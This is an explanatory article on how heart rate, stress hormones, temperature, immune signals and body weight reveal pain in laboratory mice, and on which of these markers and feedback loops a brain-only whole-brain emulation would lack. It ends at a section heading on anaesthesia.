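# Heart rate, stress hormones and other bodily signs of pain in brain-only emulations

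## Pain, the body's responses to it, and what a brain-only emulation leaves out

A pain marker is a measurable change that researchers use as evidence that an animal is in pain. Mice and rats cannot describe what they feel, so laboratory staff watch their behaviour and take bodily measurements, such as heart rate, core temperature, signs of immune activity, food intake, body weight and the level of corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents. All these measurements depend on organs outside the brain.

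Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software by scanning one particular brain in detail and building a model faithful enough to act much as the original would (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Whole Brain Emulation*). In September 2025, *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still placed mouse models at the proof-of-concept stage. A mouse emulation that ran without a body would have no heart to speed up and no weight to lose. Its brain would also receive none of the signals that a living body sends, and those signals may affect how the animal feels. Whether software can feel anything at all is disputed, and the questions below arise only if an accurate enough emulation might.

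### Nociception, pain and distress

Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain has defined pain as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that either comes with actual or possible damage to the body's tissues or resembles an experience that does. Its 1979 definition included experience "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require speech. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* why the task force dropped that phrase. According to the notes to the new definition, an animal's inability to communicate does not rule out pain.

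The task force also consulted the philosopher Peter Singer, who replied in a letter with Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea. They objected that the 1979 definition conflated what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain. They proposed defining pain as a kind of conscious experience and listing its signs separately, including physiological ones. This distinction matters here because an emulation could lose the signs of pain and still have the experience.

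Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without pain. The National Academies' *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain in Laboratory Animals* gives the example of a person whose spinal cord is completely severed. The cord below the cut still processes signals from an injury, but they cannot reach the brain, so the person is unlikely to feel it. For this reason, NIH's *Guideline for Pain and Distress in Laboratory Animals* (2026) cautions that reflex tests often measure nociception in the spinal cord and not pain itself. Pain can also occur without nociception, and *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) gives the example of phantom limb pain. The National Academies locate pain in the activity of networks that link the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, with the cortex, and a brain-only emulation would keep those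 networks.

Distress is a negative state, such as fear, sickness or pain, that an animal cannot adjust to. Specialists disagree about how far the definition should refer to feelings. The National Research Council's *Recognition and Alleviation of Distress in Laboratory Animals* distinguishes distress from stress, which is any disturbance of the body's balance or of psychological well-being. A brief disturbance may be unpleasant without becoming distress, because the animal copes. An infection after surgery that leaves an animal feverish and withdrawn counts as distress. The council's committee also warned that physiological measurements are not always directly linked to the state they are supposed to indicate.

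### One injury, followed through the body

In *Assessment of post-laparotomy pain in laboratory mice by telemetric recording*, Arras, Rettich and colleagues (2007) tied and severed one sperm duct in male mice through a cut of less than half a centimetre. Each mouse was under anaesthetic for about ten minutes, and one group received no painkiller afterwards. Each mouse carried a radio transmitter in its abdomen, so the researchers could monitor its heart and temperature with nobody in the room. They did not measure hormones or immune signals, so the account below relies on general physiology for those steps.

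When such a mouse wakes, nociceptors (the sensory neurons that respond to damage) are active around the wound. Some have thinly insulated fibres that conduct quickly and probably convey sharp pain. Others have bare, slower fibres that convey a diffuse ache. Both kinds end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. Some neurons there connect to motor neurons and produce a withdrawal reflex without the brain. Others send the signal up to the brainstem and thalamus. One route runs through the parabrachial complex, a brainstem region, to the amygdala, which plays a large part in emotion. According to van Strien and Hollmann, certain neurons in the parabrachial complex act as a general alarm for many kinds of threat. Ascending signals also reach the hypothalamus, as *The causal efficacy of consciousness* describes, and the hormonal response starts there.

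The heart responds through the two branches of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the organs without deliberate control. Sympathetic fibres leave the spinal cord at chest level, relay in clusters of nerve cells beside the spine, and make the heart beat faster and harder. The vagus nerve, which starts in the medulla at the base of the brain, slows it. *Autonomic Imbalance in Cardiomyopathy and Heart Failure* describes both routes. In the mice without painkillers, heart rate rose for about a day while heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, fell. Arras and colleagues took the two changes together as a sign of sympathetic activation.

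The heart's effect on the brain is just as quick. Stretch-sensitive nerve endings in the aorta and carotid arteries, called baroreceptors, fire with each wave of blood pressure. Their firing encodes the level of the pressure and how steeply it rises, according to *Autonomic-vascular dysregulation in CKD-associated hypertension*, a review of high blood pressure in kidney disease. The signals travel to the medulla, which adjusts the heart and blood vessels in response. A racing heart therefore changes the signals the brain receives from one beat to the next.

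Corticosterone comes from the HPA axis, a chain that runs from the hypothalamus to the pituitary gland and on to the adrenal glands above the kidneys. *Olfactory modulation of stress-response neural circuits* notes that injury is one of the stressors that activate this axis in rodents. Neurons in the hypothalamus release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH) into blood vessels that lead to the pituitary. The pituitary then releases a second hormone, ACTH, which causes the adrenal glands to secrete corticosterone (cortisol in humans). Corticosterone acts on the hypothalamus and pituitary to end the response, as *Chronic Social Stress and Immune Dysregulation* describes. It also crosses from the blood into the brain, where it affects learning, behaviour and mood. *Interindividual and sex differences in resilience and vulnerability to post-traumatic stress disorder* describes two types of receptor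 for the hormone, one with ten times the affinity of the other. Resting levels of the hormone are enough to keep the higher-affinity type substantially occupied.

With immune signals, the body acts first and the brain responds. *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* reports that inflamed tissue releases substances that signal infection or injury to the brain, and that the brain's automatic responses range from changes in circulation to social withdrawal and loss of pleasure. Researchers use the term "sickness behaviour" for the reduced eating, activity and social contact. Fever can be part of the same response. The untreated mice had a raised core temperature, but without immune measurements it is unclear how much of the rise came from immune signals.

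These mice also ate less for two days and weighed less for three. Appetite depends partly on the gut, because sensory fibres of the vagus nerve carry signals about gut stretching and blood glucose to the brain. *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* reports that 75 to 90 percent of vagal fibres lead towards the brain. Body weight differs from the other markers because no nerve or hormone sets it directly. It reflects the balance between food eaten and energy spent over time, which is consistent with it recovering a day later than food intake.

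Each of these responses is half of a loop. The brain controls the organs through neural and hormonal commands (its outflow), and the organs affect the brain through nerve signals and blood-borne substances (bodily feedback). Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state. According to *Immunoception*, the physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the term "interoceptive" in 1906.

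### Lost evidence and lost feedback

Removing the organs breaks every loop between brain and body in two places. This raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. First, if an emulated mouse were in pain, which of the usual markers could no longer reveal it? Second, does the animal's state change when its brain no longer receives signals from a body?

In living mice, too, evidence of pain can disappear while the animal's state stays the same. Arras and colleagues recorded heart rate with transmitters, but they also scored their mice by eye and found no symptoms of pain in any group. Without the transmitters, the untreated mice's hearts would still have raced and their baroreceptors would still have fired, but the observers would have missed the rise in heart rate.

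A marker can persist even when the brain no longer receives feedback from the body. If a surgeon cut the nerves that carry baroreceptor signals to the brain but spared those that run from the brain to the heart, a transmitter could still detect a faster heartbeat after an injury, but the brain would no longer receive signals about the pressure waves. A programmer could create the same situation by attaching a model heart that responds to an emulated brain's outgoing signals and displays a rate on a screen, but sends nothing back. This would restore a marker without changing the emulated brain.

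A brain-only emulation has no heart or adrenal glands, so the absence of a faster heart rate or a rise in corticosterone is not evidence that it is free of distress. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, argues that researchers can only infer an animal's experiences, so any indicator must be shown to track the state it is meant to track. Some evidence may support a marker in living mice, but that evidence does not carry over to an emulation that lacks the organ behind the marker. It is also unknown whether losing the body's feedback would lessen an animal's distress, add to it, or make no difference that matters.

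### Three kinds of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, and their formal version of the distinction helps here. They describe a system by its state x, which changes from one moment to the next according to a rule f and an input I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A system's output is a function of its state. A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the same internal rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. A program that imitated a mouse's movements without working like its brain would only be a simulation.

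The definition constrains the rule f but not the inputs I. If the model includes only the brain, hormones in the blood and signals from the vagus nerve are part of I. An emulation could therefore have exactly the right f and still enter states that no healthy mouse brain enters, because it receives inputs that no healthy mouse has. A more accurate brain model would not correct this.

The inputs and markers an emulation can have depend on how much of the body it includes. A brain-only emulation is a running model of a brain without the organs that the brain controls and receives signals from. An emulation with a mechanical body adds joints, muscles and contact forces, but no heart, hormones or metabolism. Zanichelli and colleagues review models of the worm *C. elegans* that already combine neural activity with body mechanics and a surrounding environment. A sufficiently detailed mechanical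 body for a mouse could restore some behavioural evidence, such as the facial expressions that NIH recommends scoring. It could also reproduce the movements of eating, but not the stretching of the stomach or the entry of glucose into the blood.

An emulation with a physiological body also models circulation, hormones, temperature, immune signals or energy stores. It can include some of these systems and not others; a programmer might model the heart but leave out the adrenal glands. The plan in the 2008 roadmap included a simulated body of some kind. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved whether an emulation must cover the entire body or can isolate the brain, and they list hormones among the factors that may be necessary.

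### Four ways to supply a heartbeat

An emulation without a physiological body still contains the neurons that would normally receive feedback from the body, so the programmer has to decide what input to give them. The baroreceptor signal illustrates the four options.

- Absent input means that no signal arrives. In a living animal baroreceptor firing follows blood pressure, so complete silence would resemble a collapse of the circulation more than a state of rest.
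- Clamped input is a constant value, for example the signal that goes with a steady resting heart rate. If the emulated mouse suffers an injury, its sympathetic outflow may rise, but the signal coming back stays the same.
- Replayed input is a recording from a living mouse. It has natural variation, and it may even come from an injured animal, but it speeds up at the moments when that other mouse's heart sped up.
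- Closed-loop input responds to the emulation's own outflow. Sympathetic and vagal commands set the rate of a model heart, the heart produces a pressure wave, and the wave determines the next signal to the brain.

The heart rate carries information about the emulated brain only when the input is closed-loop. A clamped rate reflects the programmer's setting, and a replayed one reflects the condition of the mouse that supplied the recording. Either could still affect the brain that receives it, so both supply a kind of feedback, but neither can serve as a marker of pain in that brain.

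One emulation can mix the four, for example by using a closed loop for the heart and a clamp for corticosterone. The choice matters even for an animal at rest. In a calm, healthy mouse, resting levels of corticosterone keep one type of receptor in the brain substantially occupied. With absent input, those receptors would be empty. A clamp at the resting level comes closer to the normal state, but it also holds the hormone there after an injury, when it would rise in a living mouse.

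## How well the markers reveal pain in living animals

The better the markers reveal pain in living mice, the more evidence a brain-only emulation would lose by lacking them. The loss would matter a great deal for a marker that followed pain closely, and less for one that changes whenever a mouse is moved, drugged or frightened.

To find out whether a marker reveals pain, researchers have to separate the effects of pain from those of other events on the day of surgery, such as anaesthesia, injections and handling. This requires four groups of animals: one has surgery without a painkiller, one has surgery with a painkiller, one receives the painkiller without surgery, and one receives only the anaesthetic. A marker of pain should change after surgery without a painkiller, change less after surgery with one, and stay the same in animals that had no surgery.

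The most direct evidence on heart rate in mice is fairly old, because operating on animals without pain relief afterwards is now hard to justify. *Comparative Evaluation of Analgesics in a Murine Bile Duct Ligation Model* (Leitner, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) compared three painkillers but had no untreated group, because such a group would not have met ethical standards.

### A minor operation with and without painkillers

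Arras and colleagues included all four situations in their 2007 trial. They ran six experiments with eight mice each, drawn from a group of 26 males, so many mice took part more than once, with at least two weeks between experiments. In three experiments, the mice had the sperm-duct operation with carprofen, flunixin or no painkiller. In the other three, they had no surgery, only the anaesthetic and injections of carprofen, flunixin or a salt solution. Carprofen and flunixin are anti-inflammatory painkillers from the same family as ibuprofen.

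The researchers tried to rule out other causes of a fast heartbeat. They gave the mice eight weeks to recover after implanting the transmitters. Before each experiment, a mouse spent three days getting used to a cage by itself, and the team then recorded its baseline for three more days. After the operation, the mouse went back to the same cage. The team operated in the early evening and left the room before the lights went out, which is when mice become active.

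Every five minutes, each transmitter recorded the heart's electrical activity for 30 seconds. From each recording the researchers calculated the heart rate and two other quantities. The interbeat interval (IBI) is the time between one heartbeat and the next, so a rate of 600 beats per minute corresponds to an average interval of 100 milliseconds. SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals in one recording:

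SDNN = √[ Σ (IBIᵢ − mean IBI)² / (n − 1) ]

Here n is the number of intervals. If the intervals alternate between 98 and 102 milliseconds, SDNN is about 2 milliseconds. Arras and colleagues took a fall in SDNN, along with other changes, as a sign of sympathetic activation.

They counted both the average interval between heartbeats and SDNN, the standard deviation of those intervals, as measures of heart rate variability. But the average interval in milliseconds is just 60,000 divided by the heart rate in beats per minute, so a shorter interval adds no evidence beyond a faster heart rate. SDNN adds some evidence, but it partly depends on the rate. If every interval became a tenth shorter, SDNN would also fall by a tenth, even though the intervals would vary just as much relative to their average.

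In the first three hours after surgery, heart rate was above baseline in all the operated mice, with or without painkillers. By the end of the first day it was back to normal in the treated mice but still high in the untreated ones, and it rose again in the untreated mice between 36 and 48 hours. When readings were averaged over 12-hour periods, the carprofen group had no significant change in heart rate or SDNN. The flunixin group had a raised heart rate for the first 12 hours, possibly because the drug took time to act. Only the untreated mice ate significantly less and lost weight.

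The observers who found no symptoms of pain had checked each mouse's posture, breathing, coat, eyes, wound and reaction to handling. The transmitters also detected no change in movement after surgery, so extra activity cannot explain the faster heartbeat. The one visible sign was poor nest-building. Twenty-four hours after the operation, six of the eight untreated mice had no proper nest, compared with one of eight in each treated group. An investigator judged the nests from sketches of the cages, without knowing which treatment each mouse had received. Checking a nest does not require measuring an organ, so an emulated mouse with a mechanical body and simulated bedding might still show this sign.

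The trial compared each group with its own baseline but not with the other groups. A significant rise in untreated mice and a non-significant one in treated mice do not establish that the two rises differ, especially with eight animals in each group. SDNN also fell at night in mice that received flunixin without surgery, so the drug alone can produce one of the signs attributed to pain. Core temperature rose for 24 hours in the mice that had surgery and carprofen, and only in the second half of that period in the untreated mice, so it did not distinguish animals with pain relief from those without it. The best evidence that the untreated mice were in pain is that heart rate, SDNN, food intake, weight and nests all changed in that group.

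### A similar operation with no change in heart rate

For *Evaluating Postoperative Analgesics in Mice Using Telemetry* (2005), Goecke, Awad and colleagues made a half-centimetre cut in the flank of female mice, drew out the ovaries for 30 seconds and put them back. The six mice given no painkiller showed no significant change in heart rate, blood pressure, food intake or weight compared with the day before surgery. The researchers suggested that this strain might not respond to pain with a faster heartbeat, or that the operation was not painful enough to cause one.

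Goecke and colleagues' control groups make the result harder to interpret. Four mice given the anaesthetic without surgery had a higher heart rate and blood pressure over the next six hours and moved around more, but the untreated mice that had surgery did not. Goecke and colleagues speculated that mice in pain keep still. If so, keeping still could have cancelled out a rise in heart rate caused by pain, but the trial could not test this.

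One comparison provides some evidence of such a hidden rise. Mice given flunixin just before surgery had a lower average heart rate than untreated mice, although flunixin without surgery did not significantly change the rate. This evidence is weak because the team made many comparisons and reported no similar difference for mice given flunixin after surgery.

Arras and colleagues proposed another explanation, that a change of cage may have obscured the effect of pain. Goecke's team had changed the cages at the time of surgery, and mice explore a new cage energetically, which raises their heart rate. This could explain the raised heart rate in the mice that had only the anaesthetic, but it fits the untreated surgical group less well. Exploration alone should have raised those mice's heart rate above its level on the comparison day, when their cage was not new, but it did not rise.

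The trials also differed in the sex and strain of the mice and in the time of day. Goecke and colleagues operated in the morning, when mice normally sleep, and some of their animals had only ten days to recover from the transmitter surgery. They did not analyse heart rate variability. On this evidence, a normal heart rate after a small operation does not show that a mouse is free of pain.

### Larger operations, fear and drugs

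The heart's response is easier to detect after larger operations. Talbot, Struve and colleagues (2022), in *RELSA*, followed 13 female mice after abdominal surgery to implant the transmitters. Their heart rate averaged 642 beats per minute on the day of surgery and took a week to return to baseline. Heart rate variability fell by 76 percent and took two weeks to recover. The mice received painkillers, and the figures include the effects of anaesthesia and tissue damage as well as any remaining pain.

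According to *What to consider for ECG in mice*, modern transmitters can record heart rate for up to several months, but they have to be surgically implanted. When researchers are studying the effects of that surgery, they have no earlier recording to use as a baseline. Pérez-Pérez, Maihöfner and colleagues (2026), in *Activity as a readout parameter for neurobehavioral research and severity assessment*, dealt with the same problem in movement data by using the end of the recovery period as the baseline, which assumes that the animal has fully recovered by then.

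Heart rate can also return towards normal while an animal remains ill. Leitner and colleagues tied off the bile duct in mice, which causes progressive liver disease. Heart rate peaked the day after the operation and had declined by the fourth day, but the mice kept losing weight, and their facial expressions still indicated pain or distress two weeks later. SDNN and RMSSD, a related measure based on the differences between successive intervals, both stayed low throughout. In this model, heart rate variability was a better guide to the animals' lasting condition than heart rate.

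Fear can raise or lower the heart rate, so an alarm that detects only a fast heartbeat can miss much of the response. In *Empathy Is Moderated by Genetic Background in Mice*, Chen, Panksepp and Lahvis (2009) gave mice of two strains a two-second electric shock. Heart rate rose by an average of 40 beats per minute in one strain and 23 in the other, and peaked about two minutes after the shock. When the researchers then sounded a tone before each of a series of shocks, the heart slowed by up to 78 beats per minute in both strains. In one strain it slowed progressively, and in the other it sped up first and returned to its starting level by the last trial.

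Painkillers can also affect the heart in ways unrelated to pain relief. In Goecke's trial, buprenorphine (an opioid) lowered heart rate in mice that had no surgery, so a slower heartbeat after buprenorphine is not good evidence that the drug has relieved pain. Leitner and colleagues found lower heart rate variability in mice on carprofen than in mice on metamizole, another painkiller, nearly three weeks after transmitter surgery. They thought the drugs' effects on blood vessels were a more likely cause than lingering pain.

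### Body temperature

Mice can respond to illness with a fever or a fall in body temperature, depending partly on room temperature. A mouse's thermoneutral zone, in which it can hold its core temperature steady without spending extra energy on heating or cooling itself, is about 30 °C. Arras and colleagues kept their mice at 21 °C, which is typical of laboratories. At that temperature, a healthy mouse's sympathetic nerves are already keeping it warm by narrowing the blood vessels in its skin, which reduces heat loss, and by making its brown fat produce heat.

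A fever begins when immune signals cause the brain to regulate temperature around a higher level. To reach that level, a mouse has to produce or retain more heat. A mouse in a cool room is already using much of its capacity to do this, so it has less to spare than one in a warm room. If severe inflammation also depletes its energy, it can lose more heat than it produces, and its temperature falls.

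Lang, Ndongson-Dongmo and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of ambient temperature on inflammation-induced encephalopathy in endotoxemic mice*, injected mice with a component of bacterial cell walls that causes inflammation throughout the body. Body temperature fell more in mice kept at 26 °C than in mice kept at 30 °C, so a four-degree difference in room temperature was enough to change this marker. Because the dose was high, the result applies more to severe inflammation than to a small healing wound.

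The surgical studies also recorded both rises and falls in body temperature. Arras and colleagues' mice mostly warmed by no more than half a degree. Talbot's mice cooled by about a quarter of a degree on the day of the operation and were slightly warmer than normal the next day. After bile duct surgery, Leitner's mice stayed below their normal temperature for two weeks, so a rule that treated only a raised temperature as a warning would have missed them.

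Some painkillers, including metamizole, also lower fever directly, so a return to normal temperature is poor evidence of pain relief. Temperature changes are not specific to injury either. *Multiparameter Telemetry as a Sensitive Screening Method to Detect Vaccine Reactogenicity* describes using the same type of transmitter to detect unwanted reactions to vaccines. Arras and colleagues found temperature useful mainly for ruling out a serious infection.

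### Corticosterone

Blood corticosterone follows a daily rhythm. In mice, which are active at night, it normally rises towards the start of the dark period and falls by morning. A level that is normal at dusk could indicate stress a few hours after dawn, so researchers need to compare samples taken at the same time of day.

Catching and restraining a mouse to take blood activates its HPA axis, and stress hormone levels in the blood begin to rise within minutes. The researcher has to draw the blood before that rise begins, or the result will partly reflect the sampling. A mouse also has so little blood that repeated samples are difficult. Blood tests give a few separate readings, not the continuous record that a heart-rate transmitter provides.

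Many laboratories avoid these problems by collecting droppings. The liver breaks corticosterone down into other substances (metabolites), some of which leave the body through the gut. *Anxiety-like Behavior in Female Sprague Dawley Rats Associated with Cecal Clostridiales* explains that measuring these metabolites avoids the rise caused by blood sampling. The disadvantage is a delay. According to *Effects of enrichment removal on cognitive judgement bias of mice*, the metabolites peak in mice four to six hours after a stressful event during the dark period. A raised value in droppings from midnight would then point to an event between about six and eight in the evening. In rats the delay is longer, around 14 to 16 hours.

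Stress hormones take time to appear in droppings, and this delay can be useful. In the study of enrichment removal, researchers collected droppings from the mice during a behavioural test, knowing that the test could not yet have affected the samples. After an operation, the delay is more of a drawback, because the animal may have spent hours in pain before a raised value appears. An opioid that slows the gut could lengthen the delay.

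Metabolite levels also vary with sex, age and diet, as *Automated facial feature evaluation system to prevent stress of head fixed mice* notes. The study compared three ways of judging stress in mice whose heads were held still for experiments: experienced researchers' opinions, software that analysed the animals' faces, and metabolites in droppings. The three gave broadly similar results, but the researchers' estimates tended to be the highest and the metabolites indicated the least stress. Researchers commonly house mice alone when they use transmitters, and *Individualized Housing Modifies the Immune–Endocrine System in CD1 Adult Male Mice* links housing mice alone to changes in their hormones and immune systems.

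The evidence that corticosterone reveals pain after surgery is weaker than the evidence for heart rate. Neither Arras nor Goecke measured corticosterone. *The Predictive Accuracy of Methods Commonly Used for Evaluating Animal Distress* (Leitner, Thämlitz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which its metabolites, heart rate and movement all changed most just after transmitter implantation and recovered within days. Pain could explain this pattern, but so could the stress of anaesthesia and handling. Animals in lasting pain can also have normal corticosterone levels.

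### Immune markers

Damaged tissue and the immune cells within it release cytokines, small proteins that carry signals between cells. One of them, interleukin-6, prompts the liver to make acute-phase proteins, which help the body contain infection and clear damaged cells. Serum amyloid A is the most useful of these in mice, while doctors more often measure C-reactive protein in their patients. Cytokines rise within hours of an operation, and acute-phase proteins usually peak after a day or so.

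Both kinds of marker reflect inflammation, which is a common cause of pain but not the same thing as pain. If a surgeon numbed every nerve around a wound, the damaged tissue would still release cytokines. An infection can raise the same markers in an animal with no wound. Anti-inflammatory painkillers act on the inflammation itself, so if carprofen lowered a mouse's interleukin-6, this would not show that the mouse had been in pain.

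A painkiller can even cause inflammation. After bile duct surgery, mice given carprofen had more immune cells in part of the stomach than healthy mice or mice given metamizole, and only a third of the carprofen group survived for two weeks. Leitner and colleagues suggest that the mice could not clear carprofen normally, because the body removes it mainly through bile.

Sampling is another limitation. To measure cytokines, Lang and colleagues took blood directly from the heart and removed brain tissue, so they could not follow the same animal over time. In *Whole body vibration, an alternative for exercise to improve recovery from surgery?*, Oroszi, Oberman and colleagues (2022) examined the brains of rats 15 days after major abdominal surgery and found inflammation associated with the surgery in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. This is useful evidence about the effects of an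 operation, but it comes too late to help the animal. It also suggests that immune changes could outlast the pain of a wound.

### Food intake, body weight and humane endpoints

Weighing a mouse and its food takes little equipment, and the results do not depend on an observer's impression. In the trial by Arras and colleagues, both body weight and food intake differed between mice given pain relief and mice without it. These measures were slower and less precise than heart rate, because daily weighing cannot show the hour at which an animal began to recover.

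Several painkillers reduce eating or weight by themselves. In Goecke's trial, three doses of buprenorphine reduced food intake and weight in mice that had no surgery. The dose was high by the standards of the time, and the researchers concluded that food intake and weight were poor indicators of pain. Leitner's team gave mice painkillers in their drinking water for several days before any surgery. Metamizole and the opioid tramadol caused temporary weight loss, but carprofen did not. Weight loss after surgery may therefore be caused by pain or by the painkiller.

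Differences between drugs may explain why pain relief does not always improve these markers. In *An Evaluation of Analgesic Regimens for Abdominal Surgery in Mice*, Hayes, Raucci and colleagues timed the recovery of eating, drinking, movement and core temperature after surgery to implant a transmitter. They compared mice given no painkiller with mice given one in their water or by injection, and treatment made little difference to many of the measures.

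Laboratories use weight loss, unlike most of the other markers, to decide when to end an animal's part in an experiment, usually by killing it. The limit, set in advance, at which they must do so is called a humane endpoint. In Talbot's colitis experiments, the limit was a loss of 20 percent of body weight. Leitner and colleagues set it at more than 25 percent for their bile duct study, alongside other criteria such as severe apathy and self-injury.

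Neither figure marks a known level of suffering. Talbot and colleagues killed three mice with colitis and daily restraint when they reached the 20 percent weight-loss limit. The animals' heart rate, temperature and other measures had not worsened to the same degree, and the researchers thought they might have killed them too soon. In mice with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the limit could be reached too late, because their condition deteriorated over hours, faster than their weight fell. A laboratory could not apply this stopping rule to a brain-only emulation, which has no body to weigh.

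The 2026 comparison by Leitner and colleagues gives a better idea of how reliable weight is. They analysed ten datasets from mice that had undergone transmitter surgery, bile duct surgery or injections that cause mild, long-lasting inflammation of the pancreas. For each marker they calculated the area under the curve (AUC). For weight, this is the chance that a randomly chosen mouse has lost more weight after the procedure than a randomly chosen mouse had before it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

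The AUC for weight was 1.00 on the day of transmitter surgery and stayed at or above 0.89 after bile duct surgery. In the mild pancreatic disease, it was at least 0.79 in males but as low as 0.62 in females. A weight cut-off taken from one dataset and applied to the others classified at least 86 percent of measurements correctly after bile duct surgery, but only 56 percent in one of the pancreatic datasets. Weight therefore works best in mice so unwell that their condition is less likely to be in doubt.

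Even the high figures need some caution, because the researchers had no independent measure of distress. They counted every mouse as distressed after the procedure and as free of distress before it. An AUC of 1.00 therefore shows only that weight can be used to tell whether a mouse has had the operation, not how much the mouse was suffering.

### Combining markers into one score

Talbot and colleagues designed their Relative Severity Assessment (RELSA) to combine markers that respond at different speeds. They first express each measurement as a percentage of the animal's own baseline, so that 100 is normal. They then divide the change by the largest change in a reference group, which in their study was the 13 mice with newly implanted transmitters. For a marker with the value x, whose most extreme value in the reference group was x_ref, the result is a weight w:

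w = |100 − x| / |100 − x_ref|

The score combines the weights of all N available markers:

RELSA = √[ (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²) / N ]

Squaring the weights gives large changes more influence than small ones. A change in the healthy direction counts as zero. A score of 1 means every marker has changed as much as it did at its worst in the reference group.

In Talbot's own data, for example, the mice had lost an average of 10.9 percent of their weight on the day of surgery, and the largest loss in any mouse was 15.45 percent, so the weighting for body weight is 10.9 / 15.45, or 0.71. The team also measured burrowing, which is how much food a mouse digs out of a bottle overnight. Burrowing fell by about 74 percent on average and stopped completely in the worst case, so its weighting is 74 / 100, or 0.74. Combining the two gives a score of about 0.73. Mice that had a sham operation, in which the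 surgeon opened the abdomen without implanting anything, scored 0.22.

On the day of surgery, movement contributed most to the score, with a weight of 0.89, and temperature contributed least, with 0.10. Burrowing returned to normal after two days, heart rate after seven and body weight after ten, while heart rate variability and movement took 14 days. Burrowing therefore helped to identify the worst period, and heart rate variability helped to show how long the effects lasted. In mice with sepsis, a fall in temperature dominated the score, and two that died had scores above 2.5, far above any in the reference group. In mice with colitis, movement mattered most in the first days, but body weight had become more important by the seventh.

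Other teams have chosen different markers. *Comparative Severity Assessment of Genetic, Stress-Based, and Pharmacological Mouse Models of Depression* combined body weight and burrowing with corticosterone metabolites. *Robustness of a multivariate composite score when evaluating distress of animal models* used weight, burrowing and an observer's distress score. *Evidence-Based Severity Assessment of Animal Models for Pancreatic Cancer* supports using several markers. At the humane endpoint, weight fell significantly when the tumour grew in the pancreas, but temperature changed significantly only when researchers had injected the cancer cells into a vein.

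A combined score covers more kinds of harm than a single marker, but it is no more specific to pain. Its scale also depends on human judgment, because it uses the "moderate" label that European rules give to transmitter surgery. RELSA correlated very closely with a clinical score from daily examinations, but some of that correlation arose because the clinical score already included weight and activity. Different markers often give conflicting results in individual animals. In the 2026 comparison, the correlations between weight, burrowing, nest-building and an observer's score were generally low and sometimes positive in one study but negative in another, partly because the researchers took the measurements at different times, from half an hour after a procedure to the following day.

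RELSA can work with missing markers. On the day of transmitter surgery, the score was between 0.71 and 0.76 whichever markers the researchers included, because nearly all of them had changed sharply. During recovery, scores based on different sets of markers diverged. RELSA might still suit an emulation, which would permanently lack several markers. *Experimenter familiarization is a crucial prerequisite for assessing behavioral outcomes* applied a version without organ-based markers to mice with a nerve injury, using nine behavioural measures such as walking speed, paw placement and sensitivity to touch. The injured mice scored above 1 on average, relative to mice that had a sham operation.

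An emulation with a detailed enough mechanical body might produce such behaviour, but movement is an ambiguous sign. Pérez-Pérez and colleagues found that activity fell or stayed the same after surgery but rose in several models of epilepsy and genetic disease.

The score would also depend on how a programmer treats the missing organs. Markers that rely on those organs have to count as missing, not as normal, because otherwise the same behaviour can get a much lower score. Suppose that an emulated mouse with a mechanical body moved as little as Talbot's mice did on the day of surgery, giving a weight of 0.89 for movement. If the programmer left out heart rate, heart rate variability, temperature and body weight, the score would be 0.89, in the highest of Talbot and colleagues' four severity bands. If the programmer instead entered those four markers as "unchanged", the score would be √(0.89²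 / 5), or about 0.40, in the second-lowest band.

### The markers compared

In the table of bodily markers, "minor surgery" refers to the operation that Arras and colleagues performed, and "transmitter surgery" refers to the operation on Talbot and colleagues' mice, which were given painkillers. The entries on the timing of blood corticosterone and immune markers are based on general physiology, because none of the surgical trials above measured them.

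| Marker | Speed of response | How long it lasts | Main confounds | Response to painkillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Seconds to minutes | About a day after minor surgery; a week after transmitter surgery | Movement, new surroundings, anaesthesia, strain; fear can raise or lower it | Normal by the end of the first day with carprofen or flunixin; buprenorphine lowers it even without surgery |
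| Heart rate variability | Seconds to minutes | About a day after minor surgery; two weeks after transmitter surgery | Heart rate itself, stress, drugs that act on the circulation | No significant fall after surgery with carprofen; flunixin can lower it without surgery |
| Core temperature | Hours | About a day after minor surgery; up to a week after transmitter surgery | Room temperature, infection, anaesthesia | Rose after surgery even with carprofen; some painkillers lower fever directly |
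| Corticosterone in blood | Minutes | Hours after a brief disturbance | Time of day, handling, blood sampling, fear | Not tested in these trials |
| Corticosterone metabolites in droppings | Peak 4–6 hours after a night-time event in mice | A few days after transmitter surgery in earlier studies | Time of day, sex, age, diet, speed of the gut | Not tested in these trials |
| Cytokines and acute-phase proteins | Hours for cytokines; about a day for acute-phase proteins | Often days, depending on the damage | Infection, and tissue damage with or without pain | Hard to interpret, because anti-inflammatory drugs act on inflammation directly |
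| Food intake | Within a day | Two days after minor surgery | Illness, stress, side effects of drugs | No significant fall with carprofen or flunixin; repeated high doses of buprenorphine reduce it without surgery |
| Body weight | About a day | Three days after minor surgery; ten days after transmitter surgery | Illness, drinking less, side effects of drugs | No significant loss with carprofen or flunixin; buprenorphine, metamizole and tramadol can reduce it without surgery |

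## When bodily responses and felt pain come apart

In the surgical trials, heart rate and the other markers often changed when a mouse was probably in pain. Mice cannot report pain, so the trials do not show whether the markers follow pain itself or something that usually accompanies it. Cases where the bodily response occurs without pain, or pain occurs without the response, help to distinguish these possibilities. Many of these cases involve humans, because people can usually report what they feel and doctors can sometimes establish that a patient feels nothing.

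### Surgery under general anaesthesia

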